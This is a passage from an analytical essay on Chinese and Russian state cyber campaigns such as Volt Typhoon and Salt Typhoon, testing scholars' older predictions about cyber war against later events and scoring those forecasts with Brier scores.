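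The account comes from unnamed people, and nobody has published the words the Chinese officials used. If it is accurate, it is the only evidence of intent from the Chinese side. It is stronger evidence of a link to Taiwan than of any particular plan, since officials can allude to an operation they did not order and know little about.

US officials concluded that China meant the intrusions to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, according to SecurityWeek. But the intruders had hidden carefully for years, so Chinese officials more likely found this use for the campaign after the United States exposed it. Gartzke had argued that cyber threats lack credibility because proving them helps the victim fix the vulnerability. By December 2024 the United States had already published the proof, so Beijing could hint at the threat without revealing much.

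The hint had no visible effect on American policy, and in May 2026 China was still objecting to new US arms sales to Taiwan. Uren and The Grugq (2025), in the podcast *Between Two Nerds*, think it is futile for governments to send each other messages through aggressive hacking. Brenner's older worry, that a president might stay out of a fight partly for fear of blackouts, is harder to dismiss because the president would not have to tell anyone the reason.

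### Did the campaign fail?

American officials have judged their efforts to stop the hackers differently. In August 2024 Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director, said that these "just [had] not had the deterrent effect" officials wanted, according to Nextgov's *US efforts to stop Chinese hackers haven’t been fully effective* (2024). In mid-2025 Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA centre that works with companies, said of the hackers, "The good news is, they really failed." The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting* reports that she gave no further details of how the agencies had beaten them, but said that infrastructure owners had found traces of the group after reading the 2024 advisory and had asked for help.

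Walter meant that the hackers had failed to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time, as they had wanted, because the agencies found them and taught companies how to look for them. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's head of cyber operations, said that the exposure had forced the hackers to change methods and that they had focused on infrastructure around the US Navy, especially in island communities such as Guam.

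Both could be right about the victims they knew of. But early in 2026 Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, said the group was "still very active" and was still embedding itself in American infrastructure. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes him as saying there were compromised sites in the United States and NATO countries that "we will never find". He thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the hackers, but many water utilities never would. Axios' *China's attacks on U.S. infrastructure aren't going anywhere* (2024) counts at least 150,000 separate water systems in the United States.

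Lee's company sells defenses against these intrusions, and nobody can check his claim about sites that will never be found. In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs published more specific findings. Volt Typhoon had been routing its work through a system the researchers call Silent Train since late 2023, while American officials were breaking up the group's earlier network of hijacked routers. The system links hijacked home routers, other small devices and company equipment into a chain, uses the chain for about four hours on average, and then takes it apart. The hackers could build a new chain in less than two minutes. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the system was hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

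So Silent Train was running when Walter said the hackers had failed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who said it had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. Horka cautioned that his team had not seen everything the group did. A count of notified victims also doesn't show how many had intruders near their machinery.

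The government is planning for the possibility that the hackers are still there. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme through which it urges infrastructure operators to prepare to cut vital systems off from outside networks, run them in isolation, and rebuild whatever an attacker damages. CISA tells them to expect to work without reliable telephone or internet service. It would have had less reason to ask for this if it believed the campaign had failed.

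### Access that Russia left unused, and attacks during the Iran war

Lonergan and Poznansky compare Volt Typhoon with the Russian intrusions that the US government exposed in 2018. Moscow apparently didn't use that access even after Washington armed Ukraine, which suggests that a state can hold such access through a severe crisis without using it. But Russia was never at war with the United States, and the warnings about Volt Typhoon describe such a war. The Americans may also have cut off Russia's access by 2022.

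A closer test came in late July 2026, during the war with Iran, when a cyberattack hit the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to state officials cited in McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) reports that officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. Segal and Ferren's *Changing China’s Cyber Calculus* (2026) says that in some places operators could no longer monitor and control their equipment, and water pressure fell. It also cites a newspaper report that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026) says the attacks on water systems were months in the making.

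If the suspicion is right, a state at war with the United States did hack American civilian services, so Russia's restraint is a poor guide to what China would do in a war. The reported effects were lost pressure and lost control, far short of the mass casualties in the gravest warnings. Iran also had less to lose by then than China would in a crisis that had not yet become a war. Segal and Ferren think the threat to American infrastructure is greater than the Iranian attacks suggest.

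### Lonergan and Poznansky: deter the war

Lonergan and Poznansky want American policymakers to treat the two Typhoons differently. Salt Typhoon is espionage. China already has the information it stole, and threats can't undo that, so the remedy is better defence and counterintelligence. Volt Typhoon is what soldiers call operational preparation of the environment. Its value to China lies in future use, so there is still time to deter that use. China is unlikely to use the access on purpose outside a crisis or war with the United States, so the main way to prevent the attacks is to prevent the war.

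In case that fails, they distinguish two kinds of target, using terms from nuclear strategy. Counterforce attacks would hit military bases and whatever the armed forces need in order to move. Once Xi Jinping had chosen to fight the United States over Taiwan, little would stop China from trying these, so the answer is to remove the hackers and build backups. Countervalue attacks would hit civilians to pressure their government. China might hold back from these because it feared uniting Americans behind the war. Washington could also threaten something the Chinese leadership values, such as its control over information entering China, but it would have to make the threat believable in advance.

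The evidence supports the advice, because everything known about Volt Typhoon concerns preparation. But military and civilian targets overlap. The Guam Power Authority sells a fifth of its power to the Navy and most of the rest to other customers, so China could black out the island for military reasons and still harm civilians. Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral, pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *China’s cyber foothold in US infrastructure exposes major vulnerability* in November 2026 that private companies own much of the infrastructure the armed forces depend on and may not know its military importance.

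Tom Pace, who worked on cyber security at the Energy Department, took a calmer view of Volt Typhoon, calling it "normal nation-state, game-theory shenanigans". He expected infrastructure to remain a target as long as fears of an invasion of Taiwan lasted. His view is close to Lonergan and Poznansky's, without their policy advice.

Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, wants the United States to object to the access itself. She points out that Washington would not tolerate Chinese soldiers physically preparing to sabotage a power station, and thinks that mere presence in systems with "zero espionage value" should bring penalties such as tighter import controls. This only partly spares officials from proving intent, because somebody still has to decide which systems have no espionage value. Such a policy is also hard to keep up, as her own example shows. President Biden threatened Russia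 over ransomware gangs in 2021, and by her account the effort lapsed once Russia invaded Ukraine. Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that an offence-first strategy would reduce China's campaigns.

### What the case does to Lindsay's 2015 claims

Of Lindsay's claims, Volt Typhoon most weakens his doubts about the skill of China's military hackers. Lindsay (2015) argued in the abstract of his longer article that China's military cyber capacity could not live up to its "aggressive doctrinal aspirations". His remark that there was little evidence of skill described what was known at the time, and nobody has traced Volt Typhoon back that far, but it was a wrong guide to the following decade. The hackers stayed hidden for years, found some previously unknown flaws themselves, and could replace their cover in minutes. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United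 States* reflects how far opinion has moved.

The evidence is about skill at getting in and hiding. No one has tested whether the same people could shut down a power grid and keep it down. That part of Lindsay's doubt is harder to answer, because he had stressed how much testing and planning an attack on machinery takes. Walter even thought Chinese officials must have shouted at their contractors for being "overly sloppy".

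The claim about Chinese logic bombs, which Lindsay thought inflated, remains poorly supported, because the agencies wrote in 2024 that Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once it was inside a network. However, an intruder with the passwords to a pumping station may be able to disrupt it without malware.

The Volt Typhoon case has not yet settled whether Lindsay was right about incentives. The group entered hundreds of networks and broke nothing, which is consistent with the friction without violence that he expected between two countries that profited from each other, but also with China waiting to use its access. Sabotage in peacetime would refute his argument, but sabotage during a war over Taiwan would not, because the profitable relationship it rests on would already have collapsed.

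### What would settle it

Code written to damage the equipment of one particular plant would be very strong evidence of a plan, since it would be useless for stealing anything. Investigators have not published any such code from Volt Typhoon, but some of what the group took in 2025 suggests a plan. According to Dragos, the group went beyond copying office data, interacted directly with devices on control networks, and stole sensor and operational data. Dragos also says that Volt Typhoon and a second group, which breaks into utilities and hands over the access, exploited flaws in software that local governments use to map their infrastructure. Maps and sensor readings could help an attacker work out which valve or switch matters, and a foreign government has few other uses for them.

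A list of the victims' locations, even without names, would help show what kind of attack China has in mind. If the victims cluster around ports, airfields and naval bases much more than American utilities do in general, China probably wants to slow the armed forces. If they are spread evenly, it may also want to frighten the public. US officials have given no total number of victims, and have said any figure would probably be an underestimate.

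Chinese military orders would show who may authorise an attack and under what conditions, but they are the least likely evidence to become public. A serious crisis over Taiwan might reveal more, if investigators saw the hackers move from collecting passwords to taking over controls. If the hackers did nothing, the reason would be harder to determine, because Beijing could have decided against sabotage or American defenders could have found enough of the hackers to spoil the plan.

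## Does calling it espionage answer the cases?

Skeptics answer all six cases by saying that governments are using computers to do what their spies have always done. Lawson and Valeriano made this argument when they called the SolarWinds hack major espionage. Joshua Rovner, a scholar of international relations at American University, had already turned the idea into a theory in 2019. The SolarWinds hack and both Typhoon campaigns became public later, so they are a fair test of his theory.

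### Rovner's intelligence contest

Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, wrote after a year as a scholar-in-residence at the NSA and Cyber Command. He argued that most of what states do in cyberspace has little to do with force. They are in an intelligence contest, in which each side tries to:

- collect more and better information than its rival;
- exploit that information to improve its position;
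- covertly undermine the rival's morale, institutions and alliances;
- disable the rival's capabilities through sabotage;
- put assets in place to collect intelligence if a conflict breaks out.

A military contest is a test of physical power that fighting can settle, but an intelligence contest has no clear end, and it is rarely clear who is ahead.

Rovner concluded that deterrence is mostly irrelevant, because no threat will stop a rival's spies from collecting information. He made an exception for major attacks on infrastructure. Such attacks take a lot of time, money and organisation, and would provoke a ferocious response, so a threat to retaliate is believable.

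The theory covers sabotage as well as espionage, so it can account for NotPetya. That breadth also makes it hard to refute by finding another intrusion. A more useful test is whether the theory led readers to expect intrusions like the Typhoon campaigns, which were large, lasted for years and in one case apparently prepared for sabotage.

### Was pre-positioning part of the theory?

Rovner did well on pre-positioning. He cited some evidence that rival powers had placed assets in American networks, including an FBI warning that Russian hackers might be using hijacked routers to prepare later attacks. He also thought great powers had begun preparing to sabotage one another, and that the risks might explain why they had gone no further. US agencies said something close to this about Volt Typhoon more than four years later. But he relied on government advisories and press reports, so the officials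 who issued the warnings deserve some of the credit.

Rovner's definition fits Volt Typhoon less well. The pre-positioning in his list is for collecting intelligence, but CISA and its partners concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt services. In 2020 Chesney, Smeets and colleagues published a debate about the theory in *Policy Roundtable*, and the six scholars who took part were almost evenly split. In his essay there, Rovner limited the sabotage in his definition to attacks on a rival's intelligence capabilities, which would exclude an attack on a water utility. He wrote in 2019 that military preparations may also be secret if the goal is to win an expected war. By that description, Volt Typhoon looks at least as much like part of a military contest as an intelligence one.

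Erica Lonergan (2021) argued in *Cyberspace Is Neither Just an Intelligence Contest, nor a Domain of Military Conflict* that choosing between the two labels is a mistake because one break-in can serve both purposes. The Russians apparently used SolarWinds to read officials' email, but access to telecoms and financial companies might also have let them put pressure on the United States. She did not claim that they had planned to.

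Her other example was a Chinese operation against Microsoft Exchange email servers. The hackers installed web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server, on tens of thousands of networks. They may only have wanted information, but the shells made it easier for criminals to steal data from the same victims or install ransomware.

This is a good reason not to be reassured by the word "espionage." It is a weaker objection to Rovner, who had acknowledged that pre-positioned access might give a state some coercive leverage. In 2025 Lonergan and Poznansky assigned each Typhoon campaign a single purpose, which is compatible with Lonergan's earlier view because access can let hackers do more than they currently want to.

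### Does size change what kind of activity it is?

Rovner wrote in the 2020 debate that cyber operations differ from older intelligence work "in degree, not kind". Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and Cyber Command, disagreed. He argued that secrecy keeps intelligence operations small by making them slow and cumbersome. He thought operations in cyberspace had become a different activity because they can be much larger. His main example was Russian propaganda, which by the 2016 US election could reach millions of Americans through social media, and he said much less about theft.

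The SolarWinds operation supports Rovner's theory, because the spies kept to the old limits of espionage and pursued only about a hundred victims. Salt Typhoon is harder for either scholar to explain. The FBI believed the campaign had targeted more than 80 countries, yet it stayed out of public view for about five years. Chesney and Smeets had suggested that scale and secrecy might work against each other, but Salt Typhoon was both large and secret, perhaps because many carriers were not looking. Rovner's theory did not indicate how large a secret theft could become.

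Whether a very large theft still counts as espionage is partly a matter of definition, but its size affects the harm either way. Analysts with millions of stolen files can match them against other records, as China may have done with the OPM files.

### What makes an intrusion last

*Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025) tries to explain why some operations succeed and others fail. Lindsay calls state hacking secret statecraft, meaning organised deception for strategic advantage, and argues that it depends on cooperation. For example, the SolarWinds spies could get in through an update only because customers trusted updates. Rid had divided hacking into sabotage, espionage and subversion, and Lindsay adds counterintelligence, the work of catching and deceiving spies.

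According to an anonymous reader's study notes on *Age of Deception*, success depends on the target and on the hackers. An institution is exposed if outsiders can easily connect to it and it does little to monitor them. Hackers do well if they are both capable and discreet. The notes give roughly these outcomes:

| | Exposed institution | Well-protected institution |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, discreet hackers | Lasting secret access, as at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre | A complex operation that the target may well discover, as with Stuxnet |
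| Noisy or dependent hackers | Loss of control, as with Russia's interference in the 2016 US election | Failure |

Salt Typhoon belongs in the top left. T-Mobile, which searched its network for months, largely avoided a widespread breach, and the theory would predict this difference between carriers. A 2024 article listed in Lindsay's CV (Lindsay, 2026) built the theory from the Bletchley Park case. The article came out before Salt Typhoon became public, so the theory deserves some credit for fitting a case it was not designed to explain.

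But the theory does not predict how long an intrusion should last, and it is easy to apply circularly, by calling hackers discreet because nobody caught them. A better test would be to rate each carrier's monitoring before anyone knew which carriers the hackers had entered.

In a blog post, *The Fable of Dolos*, Lindsay (2025) also concludes that an intrusion may succeed at first, but that investigators will eventually identify who was behind it. They did so in both Typhoon cases, but only after years. Carriers cannot get back call records that China has already copied, even if they replace passwords. The known cases also cannot show that most intrusions are discovered, because nobody can count the ones that investigators never find.

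### What Lindsay kept and changed about China

In his 2015 brief for the Belfer Center, Lindsay argued that for every kind of Chinese cyber threat there were also serious Chinese vulnerabilities and American strengths. Judging by the study notes, his 2025 chapter on China keeps most of this argument. He still thinks that stolen information gives a country an advantage only if its institutions can absorb it, and that relying on theft can make a country dependent on others. He still sees organisational problems in China's military and expects mutual dependence to restrain both countries, a relationship he calls "frenemies with benefits".

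His tone has changed more than his conclusions. The chapter opens with late-2024 intrusions by another Chinese group, Silk Typhoon, and treats China's cyber power as real but constrained. He now looks for a middle way between exaggeration and complacency. He thinks the difficulties of cyber warfare favour the United States, but that nobody can measure this advantage reliably, which could be dangerous in a crisis. Of his earlier claims, Volt Typhoon has most undermined his 2015 remark that China's military hackers showed little skill or subtlety. Neither the notes nor the two reviews of the book discussed below mention him withdrawing it.

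Lindsay openly changed his mind about Stuxnet, the worm that disabled Iranian centrifuges. He had earlier analysed it as cyber warfare, but in the book and in a 2025 article subtitled "From Cyber Warfare to Secret Statecraft", he treats it as a form of secret diplomacy. He argues that it gave the United States an option between war and doing nothing, helped dissuade Israel from attacking Iran, and encouraged Iran to negotiate. The change moved him further from the people who warned of cyber war.

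### Healey's objections

Jason Healey reviewed Lindsay's book in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (June 2026). He found its account of Stuxnet the most convincing part and agreed with Lindsay about elaborate operations against well-defended targets. But he thought Lindsay was wrong to treat all of cybersecurity as a contest of deception. In 2021, Healey had compared relying on Stuxnet to studying the car industry through Rolls-Royce alone.

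Healey argued that most attackers do not need an elaborate deception because they use flaws that many computers share and care little which victims they reach. Lindsay had largely dismissed ransomware because the gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 received only $4.4 million. Healey replied that gangs extorted $602 million from more than 1,800 victims that year. Lindsay also thought that such noisy attacks made later ones harder, but gangs took $1.1 billion the year after.

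These figures are about criminals, so they do not show that Lindsay is wrong about states. But Healey's point about shared flaws does apply to states, since NotPetya and Salt Typhoon both exploited flaws that were already public. Although Lindsay's theory includes vulnerable institutions, Healey complained that Lindsay had not examined software vulnerabilities in any depth.

Healey also doubted Lindsay's claim that artificial intelligence is unlikely to change the pattern, because he thought it was helping attackers find flaws faster than it helped defenders fix them. The time between the first report of a flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026, while organisations still took an average of 243 days to install a fix. If that gap persists, a state will need less skill to enter many networks, and effort will limit later spies less than it seems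 to have limited those behind SolarWinds.

In a review of *Age of Deception*, Stephen Hoover (2026), a US Air Force officer, pointed out that companies underreport attacks and states hide their operations, so Lindsay's public sources may miss much of what happens. This seriously limits any claim about how common each activity is. It probably matters least for sabotage, because people usually notice when their computers stop working, and most for pre-positioning, which may go unnoticed for years.

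### Does "not war" win by definition?

If spying is never war, no theft, however large, can count against the claim that there will be no cyber war. Healey reports that Lindsay goes further, calling it a "category mistake" to treat offensive cyber operations as anything but an intelligence contest. Under that rule, even a blackout would not be evidence against him. Critics such as Kello had complained since 2013 that arguing over what resembles war distracts scholars from the harm.

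The complaint is fair when skeptics use the espionage label to reassure people. Lindsay's own example of successful espionage is Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German messages during the Second World War. According to the study notes, he calls their intelligence "invaluable but not miraculous". So an operation can be pure espionage and still affect the course of a war.

Calling an operation war does not show how much harm it did, either. Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* describes Salt Typhoon as more than a one-off intelligence success, and as part of a contest in which hospitals and power grids are always on the front line. But Salt Typhoon stole from telephone companies, and hospitals and power grids lost nothing to it.

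Rovner's label is more than a definition because he bases advice on it. If he is right, the United States should not expect threats to stop the next Salt Typhoon and should focus on counterintelligence. An example of a threat that did stop a rival's spying would show that he is wrong.

### What would count against the theory

Rovner (2020), in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, expected that if rivals were settling on rules online, changes in the pattern of attacks would show it. Soviet and American spies had done something similar during the Cold War, gradually accepting some limits, such as leaving each other's families alone.

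| Expected change | What has happened |
|---|---|
| A smaller share of state attacks on private firms and campaigning organisations | No sign of it in these cases: Salt Typhoon entered private carriers, and most SolarWinds victims that Microsoft found were private |
| High-profile, damaging attacks become rare | Mixed: Johansmeyer found no later state attack on NotPetya's scale by March 2026, but suspected Iranian hackers disrupted American water systems that summer |
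| States avoid malware they cannot control | Mixed: Microsoft found Russia trying to confine most of its wiping programs to particular Ukrainian networks in 2022, but the Viasat attack cut off customers in other countries, and Chinese hackers left Exchange servers open to others |

This record gives little support to the hope that rules are forming, but it does not refute the theory, because Rovner never said how long the rules would take. Six cases also cannot show how the share of attacks on private firms has changed.

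A peacetime attack that did serious damage to American infrastructure would count against Rovner's view that threats can deter such attacks. The attacks on water systems do not test that view well, because the United States and Iran were already at war. Hacking that repeatedly forced major powers to change their policies would be a much bigger problem for Rovner and Lindsay, who both expect hacking to have little coercive power.

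### Predicting, redefining and changing their minds

Rovner is the best example of a skeptic who predicted part of what happened. He described preparation for sabotage before Volt Typhoon became public, but he did not foresee the scale of Salt Typhoon or how long either campaign would stay hidden.

In 2015 Lindsay asked whether people were exaggerating the Chinese threat. His 2025 book mostly asks what kind of activity hacking is instead. That question is worth asking, but someone could accept his whole answer and still think he underestimated China's hackers in 2015.

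Lindsay is also the skeptic who changed his mind, over Stuxnet, though none of the six cases caused the change. A skeptic who wanted to revise a claim about China could borrow Martin's argument that China itself changed. On that view, Lindsay's low opinion of Chinese hackers may have been reasonable when he wrote it and wrong a few years later.

Rid's and Gartzke's 2013 writings do not establish how either would respond to the Typhoon campaigns. Gartzke did say then that a country set on attacking another would probably hack its defences too, which fits the suspected purpose of Volt Typhoon. He published a book on deterrence with Lindsay in 2024, but he may not share Lindsay's reading of the later cases.

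## Scoring the old predictions on both sides

Between 2010 and 2025, skeptics and warners made at least two dozen statements that could be checked against later events. None included a numerical probability, and only Mike McConnell's had anything like a deadline, which came from a reporter's paraphrase. The scorecard below groups seven statements from each side under four claims that were often conflated in the debate. James Lewis counts as a warner because he thought espionage was doing the country serious damage, although his forecast in the table is reassuring. The selection, tests and verdicts were made for this scorecard and are not published findings.

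"True so far" means the statement had no deadline and nothing known by December 2026 contradicts it. "Open" means public evidence cannot settle it, and "too vague" means hardly any event could prove it wrong.

| Claim | Statement | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | McConnell, 2010: the United States will suffer a catastrophic cyber event | An attack that kills many people or cripples the country "within the next few years" | False |
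| Catastrophe | Rid, 2011: cyber war is unlikely | A violent, instrumental and political attack carried out through code | True so far |
| Catastrophe | Panetta, 2012: a cyberattack could be as destructive as 11 September 2001 | None, because years without such an attack don't show that it is impossible | Too vague |
| Catastrophe | Gartzke, 2013: there will be no cyber Pearl Harbor, unless a foreign power thinks it can stand up to the American military | A crippling surprise attack by a state that is not ready for a conventional war | True so far |
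| Catastrophe | Gartzke, 2013: victims will repair most damage quickly and fairly cheaply | Recovery times and costs after large attacks | False |
| Coercion | Lewis, 2010: China and Russia are unlikely to launch cyber strikes on the United States short of armed conflict | A crippling attack that either country aims at the United States in peacetime | True so far |
| Coercion | Gartzke, 2013: invaders will probably hack their enemy's defences too, but hacking will not replace force | An invasion without hacking, or a victory through hacking alone | True so far |
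| Coercion | Brenner, 2015: China or Russia could exploit weak civilian networks in a crisis | Either country disrupts American services, or changes a president's decision, during a crisis | Open |
| Access | Clarke, 2010: China has likely penetrated every major American corporation and most government agencies | Evidence from each organisation | Open |
| Access | Clarke, 2010: governments are trying to hide trapdoors in hardware and software | Proof that a government tampered with a product | True for software |
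| Access | Valeriano and Maness, 2014: rival states seldom hack each other, and do limited harm when they do | A fuller count that includes operations hidden at the time | Open on frequency, true so far on harm |
| Access | Lindsay, 2015: there is little evidence of skill in China's military hacking | Skilled, long-hidden intrusions by Chinese military hackers | False |
| Payoff | Lindsay, 2014/15: China's ability to absorb stolen data is questionable, especially for the most competitive products | A leading Chinese product that owes its success mainly to stolen files | Open |
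| Payoff | Brenner, 2015: China can readily use some stolen information, such as negotiating plans | Documented use of such information | Open |

The skeptics' statements about catastrophe and coercion have mostly held up, but they underestimated how much recovery would cost victims and how skilled Chinese hackers were. The warners were right about tampered software, but the disaster McConnell warned of did not happen. More of the warners' statements than the skeptics' remain undecided, mainly because they described what an enemy could do or had already done in secret.

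### Verdicts that another reader might change

Gartzke's forecast about repairs is the hardest to score. In its favor, he was writing about attacks on power, airports and communications, and Kyiv's engineers restored power in 75 minutes in 2016. The verdict against it rests on NotPetya, which hit companies, and on the German wind turbines that were still offline a month after the Viasat attack. Someone who thought NotPetya was the wrong kind of attack to test the forecast, or who compared its cost with the size of national economies, could call the forecast true.

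Lindsay's remark about skill is false only as a guide to the following decade, which is how a policymaker would have used it.

Whether Rid was right depends on what counts as war. Watcharaporn summarises a reply by the scholar John Stone, who argued that sabotage can be an act of war if it applies force with violent effects, even if it kills nobody. On that definition, a successful attack on machinery would be enough to refute Rid. Many international lawyers instead consider whether an operation's scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. That is a matter of degree, so two lawyers could disagree about the same incident.

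Lewis's forecast holds only if a strike must be aimed at its victim to count. NotPetya disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania, but the Russian military had released it in Ukraine. Clarke deserves less credit than a rating of "true" suggests, because the Bush administration had already listed tampered products among its main concerns in 2008.

### The Brier score

A verdict of true or false treats a confident forecast and a hesitant one alike. Glenn Brier published a better method in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. Each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between them:

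Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible forecaster scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose a skeptic calls an attack "highly unlikely", meaning 10%, and a warner puts the chance at 70%. If the attack happens, the skeptic scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the warner scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not happen, the skeptic scores 0.01 and the warner 0.49.

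Suppose they make ten such forecasts and one attack happens. The skeptic averages 0.09 and the warner averages 0.45, a worse score than the warner would get by answering 50% every time. With these numbers, the warner scores better than the skeptic only if more than 40% of the attacks happen. The skeptic could therefore be badly wrong about one famous case and still be the better forecaster.

The score gives every event the same weight, however much damage it does. A government could accept the skeptic's 10% and still spend heavily on defence, because a missed attack might cost far more than a false alarm.

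### What did "unlikely" mean?

Rid and Lindsay used words such as "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", so anyone scoring their predictions must choose the numbers. In a survey cited in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), respondents' median estimate was 5% for "highly unlikely" and 20% for "unlikely". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings from earlier psychology studies and gives 20% for "unlikely", 47% for "could be" and 66% for "likely".

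Context changes how people interpret probability words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what the writers meant. The average best estimate for "unlikely" was 29%, compared with 22% when the researchers asked about the word alone.

| Words | Number given to them | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
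|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly unlikely" | 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| "Highly unlikely", as in the worked example | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| "Unlikely" | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| "Unlikely", in an intelligence report | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| "Could be" | 47% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| "Likely" | 66% | 0.12 | 0.44 |

How we read "unlikely" hardly matters while the skeptics are right. Lindsay called a digital Pearl Harbor "unlikely," and his score so far is between 0.04 and 0.08, which is good on either reading. If the attack came tomorrow, his score would worsen to 0.64 or 0.50, depending on the reading.

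A forecaster who says "could" is almost completely protected, because the word is read as odds of about one in two and scores close to 0.25 whatever happens. Panetta might object that he was describing a possibility, not giving odds. In that case his warning has no score, and he could not claim credit for it if the attack came.

Readers also disagree about what these words mean. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, the best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Earlier research cited in the study found that people's interpretations also depend on how severe the consequences would be. A reader who is frightened of blackouts may therefore infer a higher probability from the same sentence than a calm reader does.

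Readers understand a probability word better when the number is printed beside it. American intelligence agencies have an official scale on which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. The ranges participants gave for such terms overlapped with the scale by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. A link to the scale helped much less, since only about half of those given one clicked on it. A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers in its reports from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look like measurements, but they got used to them.

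### Forecasts that came with a deadline

In March 2013, five months after Panetta's speech about a cyber Pearl Harbor, James Clapper gave Congress the intelligence agencies' forecast. *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List* quotes him as seeing a "remote chance" of a major attack on American infrastructure within two years that would cause long, widespread disruption, such as a regional power cut. The Christian Science Monitor's *Top 3 threats to the United States* contrasted this with Panetta's warning and listed the forecast as good news.

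The two years passed without any publicly known attack of that kind. If "remote" means 7%, the figure in Duan and colleagues' table, Clapper's score is 0.005. Although he was one of the officials responsible for warning the country, he considered a catastrophic attack as unlikely as the skeptics did.

Clapper's next annual assessment, in January 2014, is harder to score. According to the Atlantic Council's excerpt, he expected destructive attacks that delete data or disable systems to become more likely. WannaCry and NotPetya fit that prediction in 2017, but he gave no starting figure, so nobody can calculate how large an increase he expected.

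In Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), 61% of 1,642 respondents said that a major cyberattack would have caused widespread harm to a nation's security by 2025. The survey defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

The answer is probably no. NotPetya came closest among the cases here, but the usual estimate of its damage is $10 billion, Johansmeyer's is about half that, and the losses were spread across many countries. Treating the 61% as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Counting years of stolen trade secrets as a single attack might change the answer to yes and the score to 0.15.

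The 61% is a rough measure, however, because it is the share of people who said yes, and some of them may have only slightly preferred that answer. The respondents had also chosen to take part. One who said yes, the company director Dave Kissoondoyal, wrote that he would not say a major attack would have caused widespread harm, only that the risks would be there.

The most systematic scoring comes from a Metaculus forecasting tournament that ended in June 2023. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023), in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*, reported that 31 yes-or-no questions had clear answers, 30 of them no. The crowd gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 28 questions.

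On the logarithmic score used here, a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. The crowd averaged 0.43, better than the 0.29 average for all yes-or-no questions on the site, but it was still too ready to expect something dramatic. Someone who said no every time would have been right 30 times, and someone who gave every event a 10% chance would have averaged about 0.75.

Brooks and colleagues drew a similar lesson, that major cyber incidents are rarer than the attention they get would suggest. But some of the questions were about legislation or official statements, so 30 out of 31 is not a failure rate for warnings of attack. Many others were about what would become public. One was whether anyone would discover a serious break-in to a software supply chain during 2022, and the answer was no. Salt Typhoon was under way throughout the tournament, but a forecaster who had known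 about it would have received no credit for it.

The data firm Cyentia also tests its own forecasts in public. But its *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* covers the chance that an organisation will have a security incident, whoever is responsible, so it provides little evidence about states.

### The warnings that failed are missing from the six cases

People collected OPM, Equifax, NotPetya, SolarWinds and the two Typhoon campaigns because they seemed to show that the skeptics were wrong, so the list is useless for judging how often warnings come true. It would look the same whether officials had issued six warnings that all came true or sixty of which only six did.

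Failed predictions are easy to forget because nothing happened. Examples include McConnell's predicted catastrophe and the decisive cyber campaign that many people expected in Ukraine in 2022. Eichensehr wrote that cyber operations seemed to play only a limited part in the opening stages of that war. A fair test would start with every official warning since 2010 and follow each one to its outcome. The scorecard above avoids the worst of the problem by starting from statements instead of disasters, but it still overrepresents statements memorable enough for other writers to quote.

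A list of cases chosen because skeptics underestimated them also leaves out comparable harm by criminals. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) describes an attack on the food distributor United Natural Foods by Scattered Spider, a loose group of young Americans and Britons. The company shut down its networks for ten days and lost up to $400 million, more than Maersk reported losing to NotPetya. Estimating the danger from states requires knowing how much of the total harm comes from such criminals.

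### What incident counts leave out

Counting incidents avoids the problem of hand-picked cases only if the counts are reasonably complete. In a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in Shostack + Friends' *The Fog of Reporting on Cyberwar*, Valeriano and Maness counted 95 cyberattacks among 20 of 124 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Their later study, from 2014, lists 110 incidents for the same years. The definitions may have changed, or more operations from that period may have come to light.

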